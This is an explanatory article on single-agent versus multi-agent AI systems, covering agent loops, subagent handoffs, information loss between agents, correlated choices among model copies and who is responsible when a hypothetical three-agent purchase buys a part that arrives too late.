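# One AI model with tools or several AI agents: where decisions are made and who is responsible for them

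## How a single agent and a multi-agent system work

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a payment, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or gives up. A firm can give a whole task to one agent (a single-agent system) or divide it among several agents that pass work to each other (a multi-agent system). Both designs can use the same model and tools, but they differ in where decisions are made. A single agent makes every choice and can see the record of its earlier choices. In a multi-agent system, each agent works from what the others have passed on, and its output limits what later agents can do. The design affects how well the system works, how people can test and direct it, how they find the cause of a failure, and who is responsible for the result.

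### One model in a loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers first train it on a vast amount of writing to predict what comes next. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the recent improvement in agents to further training, in which models practise making plans and using software. They use "planning" to mean output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they make no claim about understanding or intent. The same caution applies to words like "choose" and "decide" when they describe what an agent does.

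A model's context is the text it can read when it makes its next choice. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, assembles this context. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, gathers the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. It sends these as text, which another program turns into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model responds with new tokens, which are turned back into text. Codex sends the entire conversation with every new request to the model, so the agent's apparent memory is a growing document that the model rereads each time.

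A model on its own can only write. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for a program to do something, such as list the files in a folder or pay an invoice. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. Because calls go through the harness, the people who run it can also refuse them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its developer documentation that a blocked call returns a rejection message instead of a result. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

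The same documentation gives a short example. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. Claude's first tool call runs the tests, and three fail. Claude reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. All three now pass. Claude then tells the user this in a sentence, and the loop ends because that output contains no tool call.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this loop as three equations. For a single agent they come to:

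$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, which is everything that has happened in the run so far, and $\pi$ is the rule, carried out by the language model, that turns a history into an action $\alpha_t$. The environment $E$, which is the part of the world the tools can reach, returns an observation $o_t$. The sign $\oplus$ appends the new action and observation to the history, and the cycle repeats. In the job above, $h_0$ is the request to fix the tests, $\alpha_0$ is the command that runs them, $o_0$ is the report of three failures, and $h_1$ contains all three. An agent in this definition also has a fixed set of possible actions, made up of the tools it can call and the values it can give them.

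The first equation matters most for comparing the two designs. In it, an action depends only on the history and on what the model learned in training. If a delivery date never enters $h_t$, it cannot affect $\alpha_t$, however capable the model is.

A single agent can lose part of its history, even though it is designed to work in one continuing context. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one request, and a long job can fill it. Codex and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) both deal with this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness puts back into every request.

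Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one with a "solitary reasoning locus", meaning that one running copy of a model controls one sequence of perceiving, planning and acting. The system is still a single agent if it has sixteen tools or criticises its own draft. It is harder to tell a tool from a second agent when the tool itself contains a language model.

### Several agents, several contexts

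In the full definition, an agent system has a set of agents, a shared environment, a pattern of communication, and a policy for directing the work. A system with more than one agent is a multi-agent system. The three equations still hold for each agent, but each agent now has its own history. Agent 2 chooses based on $h_2$ and never reads $h_1$, so it can learn what agent 1 found out only through a message or a change in the shared environment.

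Two agents that run side by side without any way to affect each other are two single-agent systems, not a multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent can affect what another does or knows, whether it is a structured request between programs, a message in ordinary language or a folder that both can read and write. They also point out that a developer can start the same agent several times from one specification. Each running copy has its own context and counts as a separate agent, so all ten agents in a team may run on the same model.

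The point at which one agent passes work or a message to another is a handoff, and very little may cross it. In Claude Code an agent can start subagents, which receive a task from it and report back. Anthropic documents what travels between them. A subagent normally begins without any of the main agent's conversation. The only content the main agent gives it is the text of the assignment, and only the subagent's final message comes back, which the main agent may then shorten again before it answers the user. (Developers can also allow a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.)

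Designers often want to narrow the information that one agent passes to another. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that must look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order record adds more than 2,000 tokens to the context, nearly all of them useless for the diagnosis, and a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant text accumulates. A separate lookup agent can read the record and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. But the lookup agent then decides what matters, and the support agent cannot see what was left out. Anthropic also describes teams of agents with separate roles for planning, programming and testing that lost context at every handoff, and compares the effect to the game of telephone.

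Agents can also coordinate through shared files. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental Claude Code feature that works this way. A lead agent creates a list of tasks, and the other agents claim tasks from it. A file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task, and a task that depends on unfinished work can't be claimed until that work is complete. Each agent also has a mailbox file where the other agents can leave it messages.

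The lead in such a team is an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts. Kim and colleagues write that an orchestrator's policy must specify how to combine the subagents' results, whether the orchestrator can override them, whether memory carries over between rounds of work, and when to stop. They distinguish directing the work from communication, since agents can exchange many messages without any of them being in charge.

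An orchestrator decides how to divide a task, and it can do so badly. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, set in the building game Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three actions: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team gave the recipe to one agent, a check of the available materials to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup takes no time and every agent can see the materials, so only the crafting agent was needed.

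Four layouts cover much of current practice, and Kim and colleagues compare them by how many times each one runs the model. Suppose that a single agent needs up to $k$ passes through its loop, and that a team has $n$ agents that each need up to $k$ passes.

- **Independent.** The agents work without any contact, and a final step collects their answers. In Kim and colleagues' version this step only joins the answers together and does not compare them. The cost is about $nk$ runs of the model.
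- **Centralised.** An orchestrator hands out work and collects the results over $r$ rounds, and the subagents communicate only with the orchestrator. The cost is about $rnk$.
- **Decentralised.** Every agent can message every other, and they debate for $d$ rounds until they reach a consensus, with nobody in charge. The cost is about $dnk$.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the work as in the centralised layout, but the subagents can also exchange a limited number of messages among themselves, which adds to the cost.

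If three agents make ten passes each, the independent layout takes roughly 30 runs and the centralised one, with two rounds, takes roughly 60. A single agent takes 10. Whether the extra work improves the results depends heavily on the task.

### How firms and developers use agents in 2026

In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures cover agents of every kind, most of which probably work alone. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that firms often had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Some firms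 did connect agents in stages, with one agent sorting incoming questions and handing each to a specialist agent. Those firms usually passed on the full original context, which left little room for misunderstanding.

Commercial coding agents routinely start subagents to work on parts of a job in parallel, even when the user hasn't asked for them, so a person who believes they are using one agent may be using a dozen. According to Anthropic, Claude decides when to start subagents and how many, and subagents can start others, so one request can lead to several layers of agents. Developers can limit the number of layers, the number of agents running at once and the money spent.

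*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with one of the largest teams, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and submitted finished proofs to a shared file store. Apart from the hierarchy, they received no guidance on how to organise themselves. Mathematics suits such a team unusually well because a program can check every proof an agent submits, whereas few purchases or business decisions can be checked this way.

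Agents that serve different people have also begun to interact. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) point to a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents add food to one group order, and to a feature of the messaging service Slack that brings coding agents into channels a whole team uses. Here no single user directs all the agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls true multi-agent systems "still in their infancy". In its account, agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with clear requests and answers, but do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

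### A part due on Friday

An imaginary purchase will serve to compare the two designs. A firm needs a machine part by Friday and leaves the buying to AI.

In design A, a single model uses a search tool to find suppliers, compares their prices and delivery dates, and uses a payment tool to pay one of them. The request for delivery by Friday is at the top of its context, and the suppliers' offers are added as it searches. The model can still make mistakes, such as misreading a date, but it pays in the same context in which it read the offers.

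In design B, the firm divides the job among three agents. A Scout searches the market and draws up a shortlist of suppliers, an Analyst ranks the shortlist, and a Buyer takes the ranking and pays. This chain is simpler than any of the four layouts because the firm's staff fixed the order of the roles beforehand and there is no orchestrator. Each agent has its own context, with an instruction for its role and the output of the agent before it. Unlike the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted, this one does not pass the full record from each agent to the next.

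Design B pays for a part that arrives the following week. Only one supplier could have delivered by Friday, but the Scout had left it off the shortlist because its price was high. The Analyst ranked the remaining suppliers by price alone, and the Buyer paid the top-ranked one without checking the delivery date. Every tool worked correctly, and each agent handed over work that looked finished.

The manager who needed the part now wants to know what happened. The Buyer sent the money, but it relied on the Analyst's ranking of the Scout's list, and somebody at the firm had written their roles. Who decided to buy a part that would come too late, who could have stopped the purchase and when, and who is responsible for it?

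## What makes a component a decision-maker and not a tool

Identifying who decided to buy the late part requires separating the decisions from the work of carrying them out. The payment program transferred the firm's money but had no influence on which supplier received it. The Scout also took a request and returned a result, but its result excluded the only supplier that could have delivered by Friday.

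### What counts as a decision

A component of an AI system makes a decision when it makes a choice that its caller, the person or other part of the system that sent the request, left open. If the firm asks a program for every supplier that stocks the part, sorted by price, it has settled the list's contents and order, so the program has nothing left to decide. But the firm asked the Scout for a shortlist, so the Scout had to choose any rule for excluding suppliers that the firm did not give.

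*Agents are not tools*, a post on Google's developer forum, distinguishes agents from tools by the states a request can be in. It defines a tool as a time-limited action that maps a structured input to a structured output, $f: X \to Y$, where anything outside the permitted inputs $X$ or outputs $Y$ is an error. A request to a tool is therefore in progress, complete or failed. An agent can also reply with the job unfinished. For example, an agent asked to update a customer's address might reply that the customer must first prove the new address, or that the account needs a phone number too. The job then stays unfinished until the caller responds, which may never happen.

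By that test, the Scout behaved like a tool, because it returned a complete list and asked no questions. The post describes a real feature of how agents converse, but a component can decide an open question without raising it, and those decisions are the easiest to miss.

Whether a component decides anything also depends on what the caller asks of it. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) describe a restaurant's agent that orders an ingredient from a supplier's agent, which may suggest a substitute if the ingredient has run out. They write that the boundary between tool and agent depends on the interaction, not the code behind it, and that one system may offer both kinds of connection. The supplier's agent has almost nothing to decide if the restaurant asks only for today's price of a numbered item, but a great deal if it asks for "something green for tonight".

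### Four questions to ask of a component

One way to test whether a component chooses among open options is to change the consequences of its choice and see whether it chooses differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its way of choosing if its choices had different effects. Suppose the firm tells the Analyst that a part arriving after Friday is worthless. If the Analyst then ranks the suppliers differently, their order was open and the Analyst was choosing it. A program that sorts suppliers by price would return the same order whether or not late parts were worthless.

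A component can also have information that its caller lacks. The Scout had read every supplier's offer, but the Analyst saw only the shortlist, so the Analyst could not notice or object to an omission. This matters even when the component can give only a few answers. If it must say yes or no to "can anyone deliver by Friday?", a caller that cannot see the offers has to rely on its answer. Some systems are built this way on purpose. Agent2Agent (A2A), the standard that the restaurant's agent uses to reach its supplier, is meant for independent agents that may work from private information, and the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes such agents as "often opaque".

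A choice that the caller can inspect and reverse is closer to a proposal than a decision. The firm could have overruled the Analyst's ranking at any time before the Buyer paid, if someone had looked at it, but it might not be able to recover the payment. Reid and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent can decide on and execute actions independently, and note that the harness can limit it with approval checkpoints. The same model with the same instructions therefore has less autonomy in a firm where a person must approve each payment.

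The last test is whether the component has its own instructions. The Analyst had a role description that the Scout never saw. A supplier's agent follows the supplier's instructions, which may be to clear old stock first. When a component's instructions differ from its caller's aims, it can follow those instructions exactly and still choose badly for the caller.

### Two ways to count agents

These questions apply to one component at a time, and the answers can be "partly". Researchers who compare whole systems need to put each system in a category, and two published criteria do this differently.

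Kim and colleagues count agents by the number of reasoning loops, whether or not the loops exchange anything. They therefore treat a model that criticises its own draft as a single agent, because it does so within one loop.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses information flow as the criterion instead. It tests whether a team of models beats a single model given comparable resources, so it has to separate the benefit of communication from the benefit of extra computing. Its basic unit is a thread, a sequence of model calls in which each call reads only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. A system is multi-agent if at least one call reads the output of another thread, even if the model then ignores what it read. If a model answers the same question sixteen times and a program counts the votes, the system is single-agent because no call has read another's answer. If one more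 model call reads the sixteen answers and writes a final one, the system becomes the smallest kind of multi-agent system.

The two criteria can classify the independent layout differently. In this layout, agents work without communicating and a final step collects their answers. Kim and colleagues call it multi-agent because it has more than one agent. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's criterion, it is multi-agent only if a model, rather than an ordinary program, reads and combines the answers.

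### Hard cases

The table applies both criteria to six kinds of component, and adds what each one's caller typically leaves open.

| Case | Places of reasoning | Information flow | What the caller leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Tool | Tool | Nothing |
| Search engine that ranks results | Tool | Tool | What makes one result better than another |
| Language model wrapped as a tool | Second agent, if it has its own loop | Second agent | What to keep and what to drop |
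| One model playing several roles in one context | One agent | One agent | The content of each role's work |
| Fixed chain of model calls | Several agents, if each call counts as one | One agent, in the case *PACE* covers | The content of each step, but not the order |
| Model continuing from its own summary | One agent | One agent | What the summary keeps |

The calculator gives no trouble. There is one right answer to 17 × 23, and the caller can check it.

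A **search engine** is harder to classify than the table suggests. It counts as a tool under both criteria, but a buyer who types "bearing suppliers" has not said what would make one supplier better than another, and the engine's ranking settles that. It also draws on an index that the buyer cannot read. If the supplier that can deliver by Friday appears on the ninth page of results, the effect on the purchase is much the same as if the Scout had dropped it. But the engine does not respond to consequences during the job. If its formula is fixed, it will return the same ranking whether or not the last purchase arrived on time. Ranking the suppliers is still a decision, but the company that runs the engine made it in advance by choosing the formula.

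**A language model wrapped as a tool** looks like any other function from the outside, but it can still make decisions. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes a handoff, in which a specialist agent takes over the conversation with the user, from an arrangement in which a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool and "keeps ownership of the reply". The guide's example of the second is a research assistant that calls a summariser. The assistant writes the final answer, but the summariser chooses which facts to pass on. That choice matters more when the summariser also fetched the document, because the assistant then has no original to check the summary against.

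Wrapping an agent as a tool therefore limits its communication with the caller but still leaves many decisions to the agent. *Agents are not tools* calls the tool interface a degenerate case of the agent interface, suitable only when the caller will never need to answer a question partway through the task. Anthropic observed that current agents cooperate better in this restricted form than as peers. This is a good reason to wrap an agent as a tool, but it doesn't show that the wrapped agent has stopped making decisions.

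**One model playing several roles** can reproduce a whole team under certain conditions. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, take a team whose members all run on the same model and replace it with a single conversation. At each step their program adds the next role's instruction to the end of the conversation and asks the model to continue. In the team and in the single conversation alike, the next message is drawn from the same distribution,

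$$m_t \sim b(\cdot \mid p_i, h_{t-1}),$$

where $b$ is the model, $p_i$ is the instruction for role $i$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far. If each step starts from the same distribution, the whole transcripts have the same distribution too. The proof needs three conditions: tools must have the same effects whenever they receive the same input, the order of the roles must depend only on the visible history and the tools' outputs, and the model's random choices must be switched off or shared between the two versions.

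The equation also assumes that every role reads the same history $h_{t-1}$, which is not true in design B. The Analyst there reads the Scout's shortlist but not the offers behind it, so putting all three roles into one conversation would give the Analyst information it lacks in design B. The result of Xu and colleagues is a strong reason to think that separate role names add little by themselves. It does not cover teams whose members have private contexts, which are the teams where one agent's omission can go unnoticed.

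Papers disagree about whether **a fixed workflow of model calls** counts as several agents. The main multi-agent design in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) has a planner that splits a question into ordered steps, workers that each take one step and pass a message forward, and an aggregator that writes the answer. Tran and Kiela call this multi-agent because the components pass their intermediate reasoning in explicit messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the same design as one model refining its work in a single context. If this design is excluded from Tran and Kiela's study, the average result for teams changes from 0.7 percentage points worse than a single agent to 0.2 points better. Reid and colleagues would not call a workflow without a loop an agent at all, because it cannot try something, see the outcome and change its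 approach.

Information flow is a poor guide to who decided what in a chain like this. The definition of a thread limits a call to reading the task and the thread's earlier outputs, but doesn't require it to read them all. Read literally, the definition could therefore count Scout, Analyst and Buyer as one long thread, even though the Buyer received almost none of the information the Scout had. That may be harmless for comparing computing budgets, which is the purpose of *PACE*, but a manager trying to find out why the part came late needs to know what each call could read. A fixed workflow also determines only which call comes next, not what the planner puts in its plan.

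**A model that continues from a summary of its own context** is one agent under both criteria, but the summarizing step, called compaction, has most of the features of a handoff. The model chooses what the summary keeps, and the later part of the run works without the rest. If the summary drops the words "by Friday", design A can buy a late part much as design B did. Xu and colleagues hold that their equivalence survives such summaries as long as the order of the roles stays the same. That seems too strong, because the order determines which role writes next but not what it writes, and the model is now reading different text. Compaction still differs from an ordinary handoff in that the model works for the same user under the same standing instructions before and after the summary, so it has no conflicting orders to follow.

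### Whether many copies are many decision-makers

All three agents in design B might run on the same model. They still count as separate decision-makers under the four questions, because each has its own context and role. But a firm that adds a second agent to check the first usually wants a second opinion, and copies of one model may not provide it.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported several cases in which copies of its models made the same choices though they were free to choose differently. In one experiment, 30 agents running the same model started together on building a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had given them a subject. More than half of another group, asked to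 build something impressive, built either ray tracers (programs that simulate light) or compilers that can compile themselves. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced their total rewards.

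Anthropic says only three things separate one agent from another: its context, the software around it and the underlying model. Agents that match on all three tend to make similar choices. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in ordinary use than in its tests, because they will have more varied histories and will not all be Claude models, but still less than among people. Copies can also come to behave differently. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and let them share a forum. They built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw.

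*PACE* includes a formula for how many independent opinions a group of copies is worth. If $K$ answers have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their mean varies as much as the mean of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a correlation of 0.49 in whether sixteen answers from one small open model were right on a set of exam questions. The formula then gives $16 / (1 + 15 \times 0.49)$, or about 1.9. Sixteen copies were worth roughly two independent ones. Part of that correlation comes from the questions, since a hard question is hard for every copy, and a larger model could behave differently.

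Copies given different information can pass a test of independence and still make the same mistake. In another experiment, five agents had to pick one of four candidates. All five saw the criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each saw a different part of the evidence for the right one. The correlation fell to 0.07, which would make the five equivalent to 3.9 independent agents. Yet in the first round 79 percent of the answers named the same wrong candidate. The correlation did not reflect this because the formula measures whether right answers coincide, and very few answers were right. Shared mistakes like this are a problem for any firm that counts three approvals from the same model as three checks.

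### Which degrees matter

Some researchers have tried to distinguish agents from tools by behaviour alone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a device, by the output it gives for each input, or as an agent, by what it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour, and illustrates this with an object moving around a toy grid. A probability of 0.7 for the agent description measures uncertainty about which description fits, not how much of an agent the object is. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

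Being a decision-maker is a matter of degree, and a firm can manage without a line between decision-makers and tools. Even a program that sorts suppliers by price makes a decision when two quote the same price and the caller has not said how to break the tie. How much a component must decide to count as a decision-maker depends on why someone is asking.

For testing, how far a component is a decision-maker depends on how much the request leaves open. A tester can check a calculator against known answers, but must compare the Scout's shortlist with the supplier offers it came from, because a list that omits the best supplier looks no different from a good one. The tester also has to use the kind of request the Scout will receive in practice, since a vaguer one leaves it more to decide. If several agents run on the same model, testing them separately won't show how often they fail together.

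How much authority a component should have depends more on whether anyone can reverse its actions and whose instructions it follows than on how many options it has. The Buyer had little left to decide once it received a ranking, but it needed the closest control of the three because its payment was the hardest step to undo. An agent that drafts a dozen bold plans for a person to review can safely have much more freedom. A supplier's agent may need limits even when it has few options, because it acts for the supplier.

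Blame depends first on what a component could have known and what it was free to change. The Buyer could have checked the delivery date of the supplier it paid, but it could not have chosen the supplier that met the deadline, because only the Scout had seen that offer. If the Scout's instructions mentioned the Friday deadline, it made a bad choice by leaving that supplier out. If they didn't, whoever wrote them made the more important choice.

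## How one agent's decision limits the next

The Scout's shortlist limited the Analyst in two ways. The Analyst's job was to rank the suppliers on the list, so it could not choose any others. It also never read the offers behind the list, so it could not know that a supplier could deliver by Friday.

One agent can limit the next agent's options without limiting its information, or the reverse. If the Scout forwards every offer but has already signed a contract that binds the firm to three suppliers, the Analyst knows about all the offers but can choose only among those three suppliers. If the Scout sends three names but the Analyst may pick any supplier on the market, the Analyst doesn't know enough to choose among them. More information would help the Analyst only in the second case.

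### Choices that nobody notices making

Programmers ran into this problem early, because the parts of a program have to fit together. Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives an example in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Several agents are building a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. An orchestrator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misreads its task and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine two finished pieces that don't belong together.

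Better instructions would prevent the misreading, but Yan argues that two subagents that both understand the request can still draw in different styles, because neither sees the other's work. The request did not mention a style, so each subagent chose one just by drawing. "Actions carry implicit decisions," Yan writes, "and conflicting decisions carry bad results." If the subagents worked one after the other, the second could match the first, but then the first would have chosen the style for both. In June 2025, Yan advised sharing full traces (the complete record of what each agent did) and using a single agent by default.

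Cognition has since moved some way from that default. In April, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that the company was running several kinds of multi-agent system that worked. In most of them, only one agent changed the code, while others searched, advised or reviewed. Yan still considered groups of agents that write in parallel too fragile for most uses. Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large project among other copies of Devin, but getting this to work took more effort than the company expected. The manager agents gave overly detailed instructions despite having little information about the code, and wrote them as if the other agents had the same context.

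One of Yan's findings seems to contradict the advice to share everything. Cognition has a second agent review Devin's code, and the review works best when the two share no context beforehand. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58 percent of them severe. According to Yan, the reviewer starts with a short context and has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it may question an instruction that the first agent accepted. Because it can read the code directly, it does not depend on the first agent's account. Devin then checks the findings against what the user asked for. This is a company's description of its own product, and Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that does share the context, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

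### The cost of a shortlist

The two effects can be measured separately in the supplier example. Suppose eight suppliers stock the part and exactly one, equally likely to be any of the eight, can deliver by Friday. An agent that reads all eight records always finds that supplier. The Scout lists three suppliers by price, which is unrelated to punctuality. The table gives the Analyst's best chance of choosing the punctual supplier.

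| What the Analyst can read | It must choose from the list | It may choose any of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| All eight records | 3 in 8 | 8 in 8 |
| The delivery dates of the three on the list | 3 in 8 | 4 in 8 |
| The three names only | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |

An Analyst that sees the three dates succeeds whenever the punctual supplier is on the list, which happens 3 times in 8. If it sees only names, any pick is right 1 time in 8. If the Analyst that sees dates can also choose a supplier outside the list, it can guess among the other five when all three are late, which adds 5/8 × 1/5, or another 1 in 8.

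The top row matters most for repairing design B, because an Analyst that must choose from the list does no better with all eight records than with three dates. If the firm responded to the late delivery by passing the full record to every agent, it would gain nothing unless the Analyst could also reopen the list or send it back.

The odds in the actual purchase were worse than those in the table, because the punctual supplier was expensive and a list of the three cheapest would always leave it out.

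### Why a message cannot beat the full record

Tran and Kiela prove in general that withholding information cannot help an ideal reader. Let $Y$ be the correct answer (here, the punctual supplier), $C$ the full context (all eight records), and $M$ the message the Scout writes from those records. The proof has four steps.

The message depends on the answer only through the context. The Scout writes $M$ from $C$, perhaps with some randomness, so anyone who already has $C$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from $M$. The three form a chain:

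$$Y \leftrightarrow C \leftrightarrow M$$

A standard result called the data-processing inequality then applies. It uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

In the example, the full records contain 3 bits of information about the answer, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one supplier out of eight. A list with three delivery dates contains about 1.55 bits, and a list of three names contains none.

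The third step turns information into errors. Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest probability of a wrong answer that any decision rule can reach if it sees only $X$. Take any rule for answering from the message, and let $r(y \mid m)$ be the probability that it gives the answer $y$ after reading message $m$. A reader of the full context can imitate it, by first writing the message that the Scout would have written and then applying the same rule. The imitation $r'$ gives the answer $y$ with probability

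$$r'(y \mid c) = \sum_{m} r(y \mid m)\, w(m \mid c)$$

where $w(m \mid c)$ is the probability that the Scout writes message $m$ when the context is $c$. The imitation makes exactly as many mistakes as the original.

Finally, since the reader of $C$ can copy every rule available to the reader of $M$, and may have better ones, its best error rate is no higher:

$$P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$$

For the supplier example, the lowest error is 0 with the full records, 1/2 with three dates and 7/8 with three names. These values match the right-hand column of the table because the proof allows the reader to give any answer. The proof covers cases where information is withheld, but not cases where options are removed.

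The inequality also allows the two error rates to be equal. If the Scout has been given the deadline, it can send only the punctual supplier's name, and the Analyst will never be wrong. So the proof limits what a team can gain from passing messages, but it doesn't show that a team must lose anything.

### Accurate reports that leave out the answer

How much information a handoff loses depends on what the message reports, and even an accurate message can omit what the next agent needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two types of electrical connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. The two types are equally likely in both cases. If each agent reports only the probability that the right type arrived, both will correctly say 50 percent. Those reports don't show whether the order was correct,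 but the agents could have found out by sharing the names of the types.

Chu and Shen tested a fuller version of this task, in which an order and a product had to match on several specifications. The teams gave 44 correct answers out of 60 when their probabilities were combined perfectly. When a program forwarded the specifications themselves to a final model, that model got all 60 right.

They also tested whether it helps to ask before answering. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry mattered. When the second agent spoke first, the team answered all 100 cases correctly. When the table holder had to send what it could without knowing the question, the team answered 74 correctly. For tables of this size, the advantage disappeared once a program compressed the table to fit into one message. The Scout was like a table holder that nobody had asked,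 and the question it needed, "Who can deliver by Friday?", would have been very short.

A coordinator can also limit what other agents contribute by asking too narrow a question. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which a coordinator chose who should speak and what to ask. In some of the finance problems, one participant held all but one of the facts needed. Nearly every participant that had to speak did so, but the coordinator often asked about only part of what that participant knew, so the participant left out the rest. Teams that took turns did better than coordinated teams by 31 percentage points in this situation, and by 18 points when each participant held one fact. When the researchers replaced the coordinator's question with a plain invitation to contribute, the difference between the two situations was no longer significant.

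### A reader that misses things

The proof assumes an ideal reader that uses everything in its context, however long, which real models don't do. In Tran and Kiela's tests, a single agent usually matched or beat teams with the same thinking budget. This fits the proof, but Tran and Kiela also state where the proof stops applying. If long or cluttered text means that a model in effect works from a degraded context $\tilde{C}$, the chain still guarantees that $M$ contains no more than $C$, but it guarantees nothing about how $M$ compares with $\tilde{C}$. A short, well-chosen message may then be more useful to a real model than the full record.

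Park and colleagues found an example of this in a set of tax problems. Some participants in the teams had long source documents to read but none of the decisive facts, and they sent messages along with everyone else. The final model succeeded in 21 percent of cases. When the researchers deleted only those participants' messages, it succeeded in 69 percent. The extra messages would not have harmed an ideal reader, which ignores irrelevant text.

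*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) turns this into a trade-off that can be calculated. A single agent incurs an "attention tax" because each step of a long job adds text, which raises the chance of an error at the next step. A team of agents that each start fresh avoids this tax but incurs a "handoff tax" whenever one agent summarises its work for another. In the paper's illustration, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time, and its chance of failing a step rises from about 1 percent at the start to 5 percent by the twenty-second transaction and 19 percent by the hundredth. Dividing the job is worthwhile once the errors avoided outweigh the errors that the summaries introduce. If the error rate did not rise with the length of the context, dividing the job would never be worthwhile, which is the case that the data-processing proof covers.

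Those percentages are assumptions, but Anchan and Sen also measured both taxes for one model on a real ledger task. From the measurements, they predicted that agents working in shifts of five steps would overtake a single agent at a depth of about 10 steps. The agents working in shifts did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. Anchan and Sen ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they did not test the crossover point, which would differ for another model or task.

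### Evidence that no single agent has

The chain also breaks if $C$ does not contain all the evidence. For example, a supplier's agent may know its own stock levels and have good reason not to share them. A message from that agent can draw on evidence the buyer lacks, so it can add information.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the most extreme example. Three agents each see one fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The answer $Y$ is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Any one or two tosses give no information about the answer, because the remaining tosses are equally likely to make the count odd or even. All three together determine it. No agent could tell from its own toss that the toss was useful, so a rule such as "report anything important" would fail. *PACE* also contains the converse result that if the agents' separate evidence adds nothing to what they all share, discussion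 cannot create information about the answer. Discussion might still help a model reason, but giving one model more time to think might also help.

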